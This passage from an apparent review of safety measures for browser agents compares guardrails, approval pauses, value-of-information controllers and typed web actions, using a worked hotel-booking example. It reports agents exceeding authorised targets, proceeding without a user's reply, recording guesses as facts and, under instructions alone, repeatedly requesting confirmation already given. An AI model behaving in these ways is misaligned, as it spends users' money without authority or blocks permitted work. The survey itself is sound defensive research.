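If the action is final, only the first term of *V*(act) remains. Under the same rule, an agent that is equally unsure in both cases can therefore be justified in asking a question before a non-refundable booking but not before a refundable one.

On ambiguous questions, agents that asked clarifying questions until their uncertainty fell below a tuned threshold came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked more questions. In a simulated kitchen where the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of them when its prompt included examples of other users. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR even scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked. When simulated users could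 correct an answer afterwards, a small Llama model needed fewer questions and corrections in total with REVOIR than with any other method.

More reasoning did not replace this calculation. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was above "low". By contrast, gpt-oss-120b opened the second reservation more often when it reasoned for longer. It had seen a count showing that a second record existed, whereas an ambiguous request contains no such signal.

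Both controllers decide whether to ask a user a question, and neither was tested on a choice between opening another page and paying. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also note that REVOIR looks only one step ahead and can't yet fully interleave questions with actions, which a browsing agent would need to do.

### Rating how serious an action is

The controllers need an estimate of how serious a mistake would be, and the harness needs a way to select which clicks to hold. For *WebGuard*, annotators rated 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. A guardrail model receives the page, the proposed action and the definitions of the three levels, and returns a rating. If the rating reaches a level the user has set, the agent pauses and the user can approve, reject or revise the action.

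Without special training, the models of 2025 were poor at recognising high-risk actions. OpenAI's o3 recognised between 26% and 51% of them, depending on the group of websites and the form of the input. A small Qwen model trained on the ratings recognised between 83% and 90% on three of the four groups. On social and entertainment sites, which it had not been trained on, it recognised only 67%, so about a third of high-risk actions there would go through without a pause.

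The models also raised false alarms. Some rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk although it only led to the next page. It is often impossible to tell in advance whether a button commits the user. In an example from *MobileGrail* (2026), tapping "Delete link" on a phone opens a confirmation dialog, but tapping "Share" sends the item at once if the user has already picked a recipient. A guardrail that waits for a confirmation screen may therefore object too late, so *MobileGrail* doesn't penalise its guardrail for objecting to the first tap when it is unclear whether that tap commits the user. This is sensible before a payment, where a late alarm can cost the user €200 and an early one only makes them answer a question.

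Newer guardrails also check actions against what the user asked for. *OSGuard* (2026) gives the guardrail the user's task along with the screen and the action, and counts an action as unsafe if it creates a material risk beyond what the task requires. The checker in *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) predicts everything an action would commit the user to, including options the site has preselected, and accepts a commitment only if the user's own words, not anything on the web page, authorise it. On a booking site, such a checker could stop an agent from buying preselected travel insurance. It is less certain to catch the missing parking, because the user did authorise a hotel booking, and the checker would have to detect that the slogan doesn't meet the user's condition.

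### Asking for approval

A guardrail needs to be able to ask the user about a doubtful action, as well as allow or block it. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) points out that blocking such an action takes the decision away from the user, while executing it means acting without the user's authority.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe how an agent should pause before acting. If a required detail is missing, the agent should ask for it. If it can't confirm the current state, it should make one limited check and hand over to a person if the doubt remains. If the action creates a commitment, it should state exactly what it is about to do and ask for approval of that step, which is more useful than asking "Are you sure?"

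The study tested such pauses in 144 simulated office scenarios, such as paying a bonus or deleting a database. In the 120 unsafe scenarios, the agent lacked something it needed. In the 24 safe ones, the user had supplied it. Each agent ran with no policy, with written instructions to pause, and with a harness that enforced the pauses. A separate model in the harness judged whether the user had approved the action. Each table cell gives the percentage of unsafe scenarios in which the agent held back, then the percentage of safe ones it completed.

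| Model | No policy | Instructions only | Enforced by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68 / 71 | 78 / 79 | 90 / 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 / 25 | 76 / 4 | 91 / 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74 / 54 | 78 / 67 | 88 / 83 |

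Instructions alone had erratic effects. GPT-4o and the Claude models took them so literally that they kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. Enforcement made all seven models safer, and six of them also completed more of the safe tasks than they had with no policy. Llama, which had rarely hesitated without a policy, completed fewer. There were only 24 safe scenarios, so each one accounts for about four percentage points and small differences between models mean little.

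A simpler method is to ask the agent whether it should commit. *SEAM* (2026) replayed booking runs up to the review page, where the next click would commit the user, and asked the agent whether to submit. The question lowered harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 points and reduced legitimate bookings by less than 3. Harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points when the decisive fact was on the review page, but the question had almost no effect when the agent had read that fact in an email several steps earlier. The payment page for a booking in Ghent would show the price and dates but probably not the parking, so asking only "Should I pay?" would help little. The harness would have to display the user's requirements, and the evidence for each, beside the question.

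Companies have built confirmations into browser agents since early 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes confirmation prompts before critical actions, and its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the later agent expanded on these controls. OpenAI's help page adds a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites, and warns that such measures do not eliminate all risks. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists checking out a shopping cart as a step that needs the user's input. It also notes that the agent can in some cases proceed when it asks for feedback and gets none. An agent should never do this before making a non-refundable payment.

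Newer models are better at staying within their instructions. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But this is a different problem from premature commitment, because an agent that pays for the hotel in Ghent does what the user authorised, but without enough evidence.

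### Typed actions

A click carries no description of its effect, so guardrails can only infer what a button does. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that websites instead offer agents "web verbs", which are named operations with defined inputs, structured results and documented behaviour. A booking site might offer one verb to search for rooms, another to fetch a hotel's facilities and a third to book. The booking verb marks exactly where the agent commits, and it can carry preconditions that software checks before it runs. For example, the harness can require that the facilities record for the same hotel lists parking.

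Jiang and colleagues built a prototype with verbs for more than ten websites and report that it completed all of the more than one hundred complex tasks they tried. They also describe a browser agent that had to rank hotels by their total distance from several museums. It entered the museums as stops on a single route and used the length of that route, so it ranked the hotels by the wrong quantity even though no click failed. A program built from verbs computed the distance to each museum and added them up.

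The main drawback is that someone has to write and maintain the verbs. Sites may see no reason to do so, although Jiang and colleagues reply that outside developers could start by wrapping existing pages, much as they write browser extensions. A verb can also cover too much. If one verb handles the whole purchase from search to payment, the agent has no chance to compare hotels or ask the user. Jiang and colleagues suggest that for consequential steps, the agent could prepare everything and leave the confirmation to the user.

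### Which measures would catch the error in Ghent

In the original example, the agent read "ideal for drivers", wrote "this hotel has parking" and was one click from a non-refundable payment.

| Measure | What happens before the payment | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence requirement | The harness holds the click until the agent has opened the details page | The agent misreads the page, or the harness gives way after three holds |
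| Alternative routes with completion | The harness opens the page itself and, if necessary, emails the hotel | A model accepts the slogan as proof |
| Value-of-information controller | At 80% confidence, a look is worth €40 and costs €1, so the agent looks | The agent treats parking as certain |
| Severity rating with a general prompt | The user sees "Pay €128 for this room?" | The prompt doesn't mention parking |
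| Prompt that names the gap | The user sees that nothing has confirmed the parking | The agent doesn't know there is a gap, or the user doesn't read the prompt |
| Question to the agent itself | The agent reconsiders on the payment page | The page has no information about parking |
| Typed booking action | The booking fails unless the hotel's record lists parking | The site offers no such action, or the record is wrong |

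The controller and the prompt that names the gap both need the agent to detect its own uncertainty, so they are weakest in this case, where the agent has already recorded a guess as a fact in its notes. The evidence requirement and the typed action don't depend on that detection, so they are the most likely to catch this error. A harness could combine them with the others by holding every non-refundable payment until the details page is open, and asking the user only if the page doesn't resolve the uncertainty.

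At the refundable rate, the same hold would gain nothing, because a look is worth only the €1 it costs. The harness therefore still has to identify which rate the agent has chosen. It can often get this from the cancellation terms, and should treat the rate as non-refundable if it can't find them.

### Objections

The most common complaint about such measures is that they produce too many questions. A harness that accounts for the stakes would ask far less often before refundable bookings, where mistakes are easy to undo. It can also have the agent check a web page first, which takes none of the user's attention. But reducing questions in these ways depends on reasonable estimates, and Dong and colleagues' controller asked too often when the penalty for asking was high.

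Users may also approve prompts without reading them. Suppose the prompt is correct that the parking is unconfirmed, but the user in Ghent reads only half of all prompts. The prompt then prevents half of the expected €40 loss, whereas a rule that makes the agent open the details page prevents nearly all of it, regardless of the user's attention. Prompts are therefore best kept for questions that only the user can answer, such as whether a garage 300 metres away would do. It is unclear how often real users approve such prompts without reading them, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian used simulated users or conversations.

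Checking before acting need not slow an agent much. ECLoop reduced token use, and an agent with PRIME's completion gate read 3.6 fields per task, compared with 3.1 for an agent with no gate. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's harness rechecks an uncertain state up to five times at half-second intervals. Such delays matter if the last room is about to sell, but otherwise they matter little compared with a wrong booking. Waiting for an absent user, however, can take hours.

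The hardest objection is that a list of requirements can't include a fact nobody thought of. Khosravi and Huo had a model turn a US regulation on reporting clinical-trial results into a set of rules, but the rules left out certain deadline extensions. Of the 70 wrong conclusions across 1,999 trials, 55 involved trials to which an extension might apply. On 600 of the trials, completion raised the share of wrong conclusions from 0.3% to 3.2%, because it continued to the strongest conclusion the faulty rules allowed. In the Ghent example, a harness could confirm that a hotel has parking and still let the agent book it, even though the garage is too low for the user's van.

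A longer list of checks can still omit something important, so keeping the decision reversible is a better protection against unknown facts. Suppose that after every listed check, there is still a 2% chance that an unforeseen problem makes the room useless and the user discovers it before the refund deadline. The expected loss is €4 at the non-refundable rate and €0.10 at the refundable one. The agent should then choose the refundable rate if it costs up to €3.90 more. If the difference is larger, the agent should tell the user and let them decide.
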